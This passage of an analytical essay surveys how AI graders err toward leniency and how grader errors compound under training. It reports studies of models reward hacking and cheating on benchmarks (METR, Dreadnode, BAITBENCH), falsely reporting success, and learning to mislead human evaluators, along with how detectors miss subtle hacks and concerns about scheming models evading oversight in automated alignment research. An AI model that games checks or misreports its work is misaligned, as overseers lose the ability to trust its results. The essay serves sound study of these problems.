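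*CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) deals with the memory problem by using trials whose results were not yet public at a fixed date. On a set from summer 2025, three leading models were right 72% to 74% of the time about whether a treatment was significantly better than its comparison. These figures average the models' accuracy on successful and unsuccessful treatments, so they don't show which kind the models misjudged more often. Counting the wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers separately would nearly complete Experiment 1.

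Two studies of other experiments also found no general optimism. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models real biological hypotheses, such as that a drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in certain cancer cells, along with results from related experiments. Half the hypotheses were true, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on average underestimated how likely they were to be true.

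The models' low estimates may have been accurate for such hypotheses in general, and looked pessimistic only because half the hypotheses in the experiment were true by design. Telling the models to start from a 50% chance that a hypothesis was true improved their calibration modestly but made them worse at ranking the hypotheses. Igoe and colleagues also trained an open model with a reward for accurate probabilities, which brought its average estimate close to 50%. Its calibration carried over to a field left out of training, but its ability to rank hypotheses did not. Since half the hypotheses in every field were true, the model may mainly have learned that rate. A grader trained this way could greatly overestimate the chances of work that succeeds only 5% of the time.

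In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had five models predict how 269 AI-written ideas would change a program's score. When an idea made no difference, the models predicted almost no change on average, but they underestimated large changes. When the score rose by two standard deviations, the best model predicted a rise of about 1.2 standard deviations, and the worst predicted about 0.5.

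The same error would look like optimism in a set of mostly harmful changes and like pessimism in a set of large improvements. For example, a model that predicts a fall of 1.2 when the real fall is 2 has overrated the idea. Bansal and colleagues also found no sign that models favoured their own ideas. But about half the ideas came from models instructed to make the score worse, and these ideas may be easier to recognise than ones that were meant to help but failed.

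### Plausible surface features

Good work often comes with a clear explanation and plenty of detail, so a grader can do quite well by rewarding these features, but not when bad work has them too. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), models chose between answers to questions about images. The answer that looked more informative was the wrong choice in 32% of the original pairs, and the models were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised this share to half, the models' accuracy fell to just above chance. A judge that always chose the answer that looked more informative would have scored 68% and then 50%, so the models seem to have relied heavily on this cue.

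*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tests this more directly by changing only the explanation and keeping the image, question and answer the same. Ordinary plausible explanations shifted the models' verdicts about as much as deliberate attempts at persuasion did. An agent's account of its work can therefore mislead a grader even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive. Advani's rewritten closing messages had a similar effect.

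Added text can reasonably have some influence on an estimate, because it may contain real information. Cho and Koshiyama added one sentence to their scenarios, saying for instance that a student had already answered several practice questions correctly. A favourable sentence raised the two tested models' estimates by 13 to 15 points, and an unfavourable one lowered them by 7 to 10. This difference would push estimates upwards if proposals contained equal amounts of good and bad news, but the favourable sentences may just have been stronger evidence.

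Surface features probably don't explain all the leniency, since Ho and colleagues report that the optimism about research proposals persisted when they controlled for them. Model judges also differ in how they treat doubtful cases. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), 60 combinations of model, prompt and rating scale all classified answers with at least 92.7% accuracy. But on the items where the judges nearly agreed, leniency ranged from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 100% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. More detailed prompts made the judges stricter.

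### The planning fallacy and the outside view

Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Intuitive Prediction*, observed that people fall into the planning fallacy even when they know that similar projects ran late. They attributed this to people focusing on the case in front of them and neglecting how similar cases turned out. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, called forecasting from the details of the case the inside view, and forecasting from the outcomes of similar cases the outside view.

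Their example was a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum. Its members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One of them then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team took eight years to finish.

When success is rare, the inside view makes a grader optimistic, because each step of a plan can look likely to work even if the whole plan is unlikely to. A project that needs ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of working, succeeds only 35% of the time. A grader taking the outside view would start with the share of similar projects that succeeded, then adjust for what is different about this one.

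The planning fallacy less clearly applies to graders, who usually judge other people's work. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994), students predicted they would finish their theses in 34 days on average, but took 56. People who forecast how long someone else would take tended to overestimate the time. This suggests that the fallacy better explains why an agent overrates its chances before starting work than why an independent reviewer is too optimistic. Si and colleagues' reviewers were too optimistic about AI-written ideas that weren't their own, so something else probably misled them, such as the lack of results.

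Buehler and colleagues removed the bias only when they had people connect their past experience to the present task, not when people merely recalled it. If models behave similarly, mentioning a base rate in the prompt may help less than requiring the model to start from it and justify any adjustment.

One experiment hints that models take an inside view. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), GPT-4.1 estimated the chance that a learner would get the next step of a problem right. Its estimates were 33 points too high on average. With more context, they were 47 points too high and only slightly better at predicting which steps the learner would get right. The experiment used a single task and an older model, and the researchers did not test whether stating a base rate would have helped.

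### The prevalence effect

People often miss things they rarely see, a tendency called the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools among other objects in a task modelled on baggage screening. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues linked the effect mainly to a change in how readily people report a target. When targets are very common, people make the opposite mistake and report ones that aren't there.

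A reviewer looking for bugs will tend to miss them when most patches are good, because bugs are then rare. When most patches fail, bugs are common, so the prevalence effect should push the reviewer towards rejection. The likely mistake is then to reject some of the few good patches.

The effect could still make people too lenient. A failed patch may contain one bad line among hundreds of good ones, so bugs can be rare within each patch even if most patches fail. A reviewer used to careful colleagues may also take time to adjust to an agent whose work usually fails, especially without feedback on missed bugs. These are extrapolations from visual search, and code review may work differently. A model that grades each patch in a separate conversation has no earlier patches to adjust to, so it shouldn't show the effect in this form.

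### Comparing the causes

The proposed causes make different predictions about how a grader's errors should change with the base rate. The table includes random error for comparison.

| Cause | If most work fails | If most work succeeds | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published successes in training text | Too lenient | Too lenient | Conjecture; no direct test |
| Training on approval | Varies by model family | Varies by model family | Experiment on post-training as a whole, with invented scenarios |
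| Plausible surface features | Too lenient | Too lenient | Experiments, mostly with questions about images |
| Inside view | Too lenient | Little effect | Experiments with people; a hint in one model |
| Prevalence effect | Too strict | Too lenient | Experiments with people |
| Random error | Estimates too high | Estimates too low | Theory and reanalysis of human data |

The possible causes of optimistic grading are easiest to tell apart when most of the work is good. Jain and colleagues' judges were still very lenient in such a case. A built-in bias toward approval or a response to plausible writing could explain this, but random error that is equally common in both directions can't. Neither the bias nor the response to plausible writing explains why Jin and Chen's reviewers rejected so much correct code. Those reviewers became stricter when they had to explain their verdicts and propose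 fixes, so the form of the request may matter as much as what the models learned in training.

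## Evidence from training and testing: optimistic graders and reward hacking

When developers train a model on a grader's verdicts, the grader's mistakes can become more common, because wrong work that passes earns the same reward as correct work. The result is reward hacking, or scoring well on a training or testing measure without doing what its designers wanted. The danger is greatest when the model can learn which wrong answers pass. Reward hacking can also inflate test results many times over, and findings differ on how reliably model graders detect it.

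### How training multiplies a grader's mistakes

In the simplest kind of training on grades, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader passes some of them, and the model learns to produce more attempts like the ones that passed. The grades are the only information the model gets about which attempts were right.

Suppose that 20% of a model's attempts are right, and the grader passes 80% of those. Another 78% contain ordinary mistakes, and the grader passes 10% of them. The last 2% contain mistakes the grader can't detect, so they always pass. Overall, the grader's false-positive rate is about 12%. After each round of training, the model's mix of these three kinds of attempt matches the mix that passed in the previous round.

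| Rounds of training | Right | Ordinary mistakes | Mistakes the grader never notices | Pass rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 78% | 2% | 26% | 12% |
| 1 | 62% | 30% | 8% | 60% | 28% |
| 2 | 82% | 5% | 13% | 79% | 75% |
| 3 | 83% | 1% | 16% | 83% | 97% |
| 10 | 52% | 0% | 48% | 90% | 100% |
| 20 | 10% | 0% | 90% | 98% | 100% |

At first, training raises the share of correct attempts from 20% to 83%. The grader doesn't change, but its false-positive rate rises from 12% to 97% because nearly all the remaining mistakes are ones it can't detect. After that, the model gets worse because those mistakes always pass, while correct attempts pass only 80% of the time. The pass rate rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the grades would see steady progress.

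Measuring the grader's error rates before training wouldn't solve the problem. If a developer used the original rates to adjust the pass rate after round 2, the Rogan–Gladen formula would give an estimate of 99% correct attempts, when the true share is 82%.

Wrongful rejections also contribute to the decline. If the grader passed every right attempt, the undetected mistakes would level off at about 9% of all attempts. And if the same 12% of wrong attempts passed at random, 99% of attempts would be right after three rounds.

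### Random mistakes and learnable ones

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random grading errors do to a common training method called GRPO. It compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If p is the share of wrong attempts, then:

rate of change of p = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

J = TPR − FPR

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the grades. The direction of learning depends only on J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Wrong attempts die out as long as J is positive, with more grading errors only slowing this down, but they take over if J is negative. Rad and colleagues trained a small model on programming tasks with artificial grading errors, and its accuracy switched from rising to falling as J fell below zero.

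Under this theory, a general lean towards approval does little harm to training, because comparing each attempt with the group's average cancels it out. For the models that Ho and colleagues tested on research proposals, J was 0.18 under the lenient standard prompt and 0.16 under the strict one. The two prompts would therefore provide almost the same training signal, although the reported success rates were very different.

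The theory assumes that every wrong attempt is equally likely to pass, which is not true in the example above. There, J starts at 0.68 but falls below zero after the third round, when the model starts to get worse.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. In one experiment they review, Lv and colleagues reversed the grades on 40% of the questions. A Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% when all the grades were right. But a Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, so tolerance for random errors varies between models.

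Grader errors did much more damage when the model could learn to trigger them. Egashira and colleagues planted a flaw in a grader so that any answer with a certain feature passed. The model trained with this grader reached 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% with a sound grader. When the flaw worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

Nobody seems to have directly measured how much a grader's false-positive rate rises during training. Most published rates come from fixed sets of answers, and Gupta and Joshi say only that such rates may be too low. They cite one grader whose false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83% as the model it was checking became stronger.

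*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update on AI capabilities, found a similar pattern. According to *ИИ уже обгоняет программистов. Но есть одна проблема, которую не решить кодом* (Antipov, 2026), METR had models design new tests of AI ability and other models grade the designs. The grades agreed fairly well with those of METR's researchers when the designer was weaker than the grader, but were too high when the designer was equally strong or stronger. Claude Opus 5.5 graded some of GPT-6 Astra's designs 0.2 points higher than a human expert did, on a scale from 0 to 1.

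This matters for training because a developer working on its best model has no stronger model to grade it. The higher grades may not come from a greater willingness to approve, since a stronger model's mistakes may also be harder to see. However, in METR's tests, the best models graded critiques of philosophical arguments better than METR would expect of experts with five minutes for each, though no public model matched experts with 15 minutes.

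Graders also differ in the kind of error they make. Gupta and Joshi report that a model grading answers to mathematics problems passed 33.6% of the wrong ones and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. On the same problems, a program that compared each answer with a key passed no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of the right ones. Rejecting right answers is usually safer for training than passing wrong ones. A specialised reward model, tested on other data, passed 2.0% of the wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of the right ones.

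### People judging a model before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a model to get high scores from a reward model, a second model that predicts what people would approve.

The study used two tasks. In one, a model based on Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Its reward model was trained either on people's judgments of such arguments or on general preferences between chatbot answers. In the other, a coding model wrote short programs and earned a reward if a program passed the problem's two easiest tests. This reward imitated the evaluators, who mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

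The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes for each question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes for each program and could run it. They didn't know whether an answer came from before or after the training.

| Task | Wrong answers approved, before training | Wrong answers approved, after training | All judgments wrong, before | All judgments wrong, after |
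|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After training, people approved the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but it was hardly more accurate. The first two columns cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from the trained model failing on a different set of questions. The evaluators put in no less effort, spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs and writing slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

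Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the training caused much of this effect. They report in their full post on ICLR Blogposts that the code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions became impossible to answer. The reward models never received the stories, so they could score arguments only on whether they sounded right. The original paper's lead author told them that this followed earlier work in which human judges hadn't read the whole story either, but they reply that those judges had other help.

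They repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer Llama model and giving both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no reward hacking. When they cut the stories short again but kept the newer model and their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. But the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell, so the original result may also have depended on the older model.

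The evaluators did approve more wrong answers after the models were trained. This criticism doesn't undermine that finding, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat that part of the study. But the question-answering results come from training that could barely reward correct answers, so the models had little to learn except how to sound convincing. These results are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

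The programming result is less clearly flawed. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, but the reward did depend partly on whether a program worked. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with these faults fixed.

### Test scores that depend on spotting cheating

Reward hacking also affects tests of finished models, since these tests also grade a model's work. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy the task forbids.

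| How METR counted the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range its tasks can measure |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. METR found in its November update that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, so that difference equals more than 16 months of progress.

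None of the three methods is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure underrates a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success gives credit for work the model may not be able to do. Excluding the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the figures robust and relied partly on other benchmarks to conclude that the model was not far ahead of competing models.

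Cheating can also inflate scores on much shorter tasks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit by the security company Dreadnode of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Without any instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% of the time honestly. Cheating, such as looking up a published solution, was involved in 37.1% of the passes. If every cheating run counts as a failure, the benchmark's own check had a false-positive rate of about 21%.

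Earlier audits had found much less cheating. The US standards agency NIST found it in 0.3% of its logs from the benchmark Cybench, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful runs. The rates are not directly comparable, because successful runs are more likely to contain cheating than runs in general. Kouremetis also points out that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, gave a pass rate of nearly 100% on Cybench without an audit for cheating. Readers can't tell from that score how much of the work was honest.

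Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it. With the strictest of three prompts, the share of runs with cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and in four the prompt seemed to backfire.

Rates of reward hacking depend heavily on the tasks. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in three machine-learning tasks, and the share of runs with reward hacking ranged from 21% for a Kimi model to 76% for Claude Opus. The Kimi model's rate was 47% among runs in which it engaged with the task. These figures show how often models take a shortcut when one is available, so they are probably much higher than the rates in ordinary work. Zhang found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of ordinary coding sessions.

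The *BAITBENCH* reward hacking rates also come from two model graders, which judged whether each improvement was genuine. If those graders were too lenient, the true rates would be higher than reported, so optimistic grading can also distort measurements of reward hacking.

### How well model graders detect reward hacking

A reward-hacking detector is too optimistic when it misses a hack, classifying it as honest work. The opposite mistake is a false alarm, in which it flags honest work as a hack.

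*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems in a setting where reward hacking was easy. Several models then judged the 308 solutions written by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. For nine of the problems, the tests rejected some valid answers, so even people found it hard to say what counted as hacking.

| Judge | Misses, clear problems | False alarms, clear problems | Misses, ambiguous problems | False alarms, ambiguous problems |
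|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The better judges made almost no mistakes on the clear problems, and Gabor and colleagues call them highly effective. But there were only 12 hacks, and the published rates imply that about four of them were on clear problems. A judge that misses 30% of hacks would still catch all four about a quarter of the time. The researchers also looked closely only at solutions that at least one method had flagged. They spot-checked the rest, so any hack that fooled every method would not appear in the table.

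A harder test gave much worse results. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 write 517 realistic records of coding sessions, 268 with a hack and 249 without. They asked for subtle hacks that would emerge gradually, and three software engineers checked the records. The best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged each session alone and 63% when it could compare several sessions.

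Deshpande and colleagues call this score the detection rate, but it is a macro F1 score, not the share of hacks that the model caught. It averages two F1 scores, one for hacks and one for honest sessions, each of which combines precision with the share of those sessions found. On the full collection, a coin toss would score about 50%.

The score also can't show whether a detector is too trusting or too suspicious. A detector that caught 12% of the hacks and raised no false alarms would score about 45%, as would one that caught every hack but also flagged 89% of the honest sessions. The two would need opposite corrections, so a benchmark for this purpose should report misses and false alarms separately.

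The large gap between the two benchmarks is probably mostly due to how obvious the hacks were. Many in *EvilGenie* were blatant, while those in the other benchmark were designed to be subtle. Real hacks could become subtler if developers train models against a detector, because the hacks it misses would earn the highest rewards.

### Rare hacks and rare successes

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when hacks are rare. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sets the threshold for each of its model judges so that about 5% of honest runs trigger an alarm. Suppose a detector with this false-alarm rate catches 80% of hacks. If 100 of 10,000 runs were hacks, it would raise 80 true alarms and 495 false ones, so only 14% of its alarms would be true. If 37% of the runs were hacks, about 90% of its alarms would be true.

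For the same reason, most passes are false when success is rare. The example grader in the section on theory was right about only 17% of the proposals it passed. In both cases, the more common kind of work provides far more chances for error. But false alarms make a model look less honest than it is, while false passes make it look more capable.

Hacks can also be common among passing attempts even when they are rare overall. Suppose a model attempts a very hard task 1,000 times. It solves the task honestly 10 times, passes by hacking the test 20 times, and fails the other 970 times. Hacks are then 2% of the attempts but two-thirds of the passes. This may be why METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol changed so much, since honest successes are rarest on the longest tasks.

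In this situation, it's better to run the detector above only on the passes. It would raise 16 true alarms whether it checked all 1,000 attempts or just the 30 passes, but checking only the passes would reduce false alarms from 49 to an average of 0.5. It would still miss four hacks, so about 30% of the passes it didn't flag would be false.

Checking only passing solutions for hacks protects a test score, but it would miss failed attempts and so underestimate how often a model tries to hack. Gabor and colleagues found that some hacking attempts failed even the tests that the agent could see.

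A fall in detected hacking is also hard to interpret, because the model may be hacking less or hiding it better. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had caught and reported some of it. METR would worry more if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR also approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, since that could teach the model to hide its intentions.

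## Arguments and early trials: automated alignment research

AI agents have found effective fixes for alignment failures when benchmarks could score each attempt. But models have done little better than chance at picking the safety proposals that experienced researchers prefer. Alignment research needs both abilities, and some researchers fear that approving flawed work could cause serious harm before anyone noticed the mistake.

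Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, and to check whether they do. Automating it would start with agents that write code, run experiments and search for bad behaviour while people choose the questions. Later, agents would propose their own research directions and measures of success, and eventually make the case that a new model is safe. The main reason for automating this work, given by Baig, Joren and Benton in *TASTE* (August 2026), is that if AI speeds up AI development, new risks may appear faster than human researchers can deal with them.

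Wrongly approving an AI system could be harder to correct than wrongly approving a software patch, which usually causes a bug that somebody finds and fixes. The AI system might stop people from correcting the mistake, and it might also be helping to assess its successor. If developers had an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving each of ten successive models, they would have about a 40% chance of wrongly approving at least one.

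It is also unusually hard to tell whether such approvals are too optimistic. Measuring a grader's optimism requires many grades with known outcomes, but a developer releases only a few generations of models, and nobody may ever learn those models' actual goals.

### How sound-looking research could lead to a wrong approval

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, set out the most detailed version of this worry in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They imagine a series of agents, each of which helps people study the next. At every step the research ends in an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. They argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if the first agent isn't scheming and doesn't sabotage the research.

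Their argument starts from tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. A task can lack clear criteria and still be easy to judge. People can't specify exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but they recognise one reliably. Working out what a set of experiments implies about a future AI is much harder. Researchers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests, signals inside the model, and smaller models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how far the results apply to the real system.

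Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes on these tasks to be ones reviewers miss. Training on human approval discourages the mistakes people notice and leaves the rest. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. This mistake is easy to fix, but a reviewer might not think to look for it. Agents can also produce more research than people have time to read carefully, and their arguments may come to depend on concepts people can't understand.

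The assessment could be wrong even if every study behind it is sound, because the studies may share a weakness. Suppose the chance that an agent is scheming is 50% before any research, and each of ten studies gets a result that is twice as likely if the agent isn't scheming. If the studies are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, and there is still a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the studies are no evidence either way, the chance of scheming is about 5%. More studies based on the same theory would not bring it below 5%.

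Studies by AI agents could have more of these weaknesses in common than studies by people, since copies of one model have the same training. The dependence between studies can also change suddenly. If a new agent learned to manipulate its own training, every study that had assumed this was impossible would fail at the same time.

In most sciences, later experience corrects such mistakes. Physicists long believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Correction works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't rely on later correction, because an overconfident assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous model before anyone found the error.

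They discuss two remedies, neither of which is ready. Developers could train agents on related tasks with checkable answers, such as predicting the results of honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over. But confirming that it had would require some way to grade the harder task. Developers could also break a hard judgment into easier ones, for instance by having two models debate a claim until a person has to settle only one point. Some of the smaller judgments would still be hard, and no existing method of this kind is good at combining probabilities that depend on one another.

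### How much of this argument has evidence behind it

Good evidence shows that experts can misjudge research before they see results. In a study by Si and colleagues, reviewers overrated untried ideas from AI but not from people. This fits the claim that AI work is harder to judge than human work, although the ideas were about prompting language models rather than alignment.

The evidence that training shifts mistakes to places where reviewers miss them is weaker. In one experiment, people approved more wrong answers after developers trained the models on approval, but faults in that training probably explain part of the effect. METR found that model graders overrated test designs by models as strong as themselves. However, the experts who read the agents' papers in the shadow evaluations had little trouble finding serious faults.

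Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are easy to catch. They cite developers' own reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. These figures show that agents misreport their work when a task is too hard, but they don't measure whether reviewers would believe the false reports.

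Model graders share mistakes, as Iyengar's judges did on mathematics problems. But nobody seems to have measured whether alignment studies by agents share more errors than studies by people, or whether someone combining the studies would miss the shared errors.

The last steps of the argument are conjecture, because no experiment has yet had people or agents assemble a safety assessment and then compared it with the truth. The claim that experience will come too late also depends on how capable the models are. Bowkis and colleagues note that current models often reveal bad intentions in their written reasoning, so people can still learn from failures. The claim is about later models that could hide their intentions or do irreversible damage the first time they fail.

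Some of this can be tested now. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes of a research project that finished after the agents' training data ended, to see whether they reach the right conclusions. They also suggest having an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while people, with help from other agents, try to find them.

### Whether alignment research is unusually hard to judge

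Bowkis and colleagues based their picture of automated research partly on a 2025 essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, which is more hopeful. Carlsmith argues that much alignment research is empirical and resembles normal science, such as biology or computer science. People have a decent record of evaluating that kind of work because they can run more experiments. Companies also have commercial reasons to solve the problems of evaluating AI-produced science. Carlsmith thinks that by the time AI can do other sciences well, we should be fairly optimistic about empirical alignment research too, as long as the AI isn't scheming.

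Carlsmith agrees that evaluation is hard for what the essay calls conceptual research, which experiments and formal proofs can do little to check. Relativity was a conceptual advance but wouldn't count, because physicists could test its predictions. Some alignment research is more like philosophy or futurism, where people seem to have a worse record of telling good work from bad. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts doesn't require a major advance of this kind, but also thinks it quite possible that research on making AI more capable is inherently easier to automate than alignment research.

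One critic of the essay objected that ordinary experiments depend on conceptual work too. The critic had found two figures for how fast nerve cells reabsorb certain chemicals, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating both experiments would give the same two numbers. The critic suggested that one experiment had instead measured how long the chemicals take to clear the gap between cells. Carlsmith replied that once somebody suggests this, further experiments can probably test it.

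When an AI reviewer grades work, a person can usually check any flaw it points out. But an approval is a claim that nothing is missing, which leaves the person nothing to check. Training on checkable flaws could therefore produce a reviewer whose criticisms are mostly right but whose approvals are still unreliable.

The experiments on research grading fit Carlsmith's view better when the research being graded already has results. So for alignment research, much depends on whether the crucial experiments can be run before a model is in use.

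### Choosing between safety proposals

Baig and colleagues tested models on plans for empirical safety research. Nobody had carried them out, so human opinion was the only standard, and Anthropic, which published the work, acknowledges that people often disagree about such plans. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

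Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Discussion helped when a researcher felt strongly confident afterwards, and those judgments matched the preferences of researchers outside the discussion 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues kept only these confident judgments on pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the label on these pairs 77% of the time.

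The 77% figure therefore applies to unusually clear cases. According to a model that classified the discussions, 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new settings. Differences in how researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility accounted for 21%, and one researcher misreading the proposal accounted for 17%. Experiments could settle the factual disagreements, which more discussion might not resolve.

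Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models, choosing the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of pairs. The lowest score was 41%. These scores are hard to distinguish from random guessing. With 92 pairs, a score from guessing has a standard error of about 5 points, so the best of 19 independent guessers would score about 60% on average.

However, Fable 5 probably had some skill. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, and when it could see the question each proposal answered, it scored 69% on the 74 pairs where those questions differed. Later models have not clearly improved on it. In a November rerun described in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, 2026), two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

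The gap between models and experts is also uncertain. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, and excluding them shrinks the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers from 17 points to about 8. The researchers who supplied the labels had also discussed the proposals with a colleague, which the models could not do.

When two proposals answered the same question, some of the models' errors came from giving too much weight to how directly each one answered it, although they were instructed not to. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by 17 points on average, though on only 18 pairs. The models also preferred proposals that they rated as important, whereas the researchers' choices followed the models' ratings of novelty more closely. The models could therefore often recognise a quality that the researchers valued, but they gave it little weight.

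As with the earlier experiments on pairs of ideas, these choices can't show whether the models were too optimistic. Measuring that would require absolute scores from both models and people.

*TASTE* gives the distribution of the researchers' 1,071 scores in its appendices. They average 2.5 out of 5, and nearly half were a 1 (a typical idea from a language model) or a 2 (surprisingly good for a model but weak for a person). Baig and colleagues also had models score proposals one at a time on the same scale, but they report only how often the better proposal got the higher score, not the models' average. If that average was well above 2.5, the models were more lenient than the researchers. Other safety researchers can get the researchers' scores on request, so somebody could make this comparison cheaply.

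The paper's filtering instructions hint that the researchers expected leniency. They used Opus 4.6 to filter early drafts of the proposals and told it that most ideas should get a 1 or a 2 and that a 5 should almost never appear. There was no comparison run without these instructions, so it's impossible to say how generous the model would have been otherwise.

Baig and colleagues also describe a small blind trial. From 40 AI-written proposals, they chose the two they considered best and submitted them to a real selection round, where nobody else knew that AI had written them. One ranked 37th of 74 and the other came last. Two proposals prove little, but the optimizer's curse would lead us to expect disappointing results from proposals picked as the best.

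### Trials with measurable targets

Models have done much better at research judgment when they can get the answer from experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, October 2026) had models design a series of experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI development, and a separate coding agent ran them and reported the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score. The confidence interval for its efficiency runs from 1.15 to 4.37 times the expert's.

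This is compatible with the poor scores on safety proposals. A model in *TasteVal* could recover from a bad idea by looking at the result and trying something else, whereas a model choosing between two written plans gets no feedback. The models and subject matter also differed.

Anthropic has run two trials in which agents worked on alignment problems with a numerical target. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used a problem meant to resemble people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. A weak model labels the training examples for a stronger one, and the aim is for the strong model to do better than its teacher. The usual measure is the performance gap recovered:

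performance gap recovered = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

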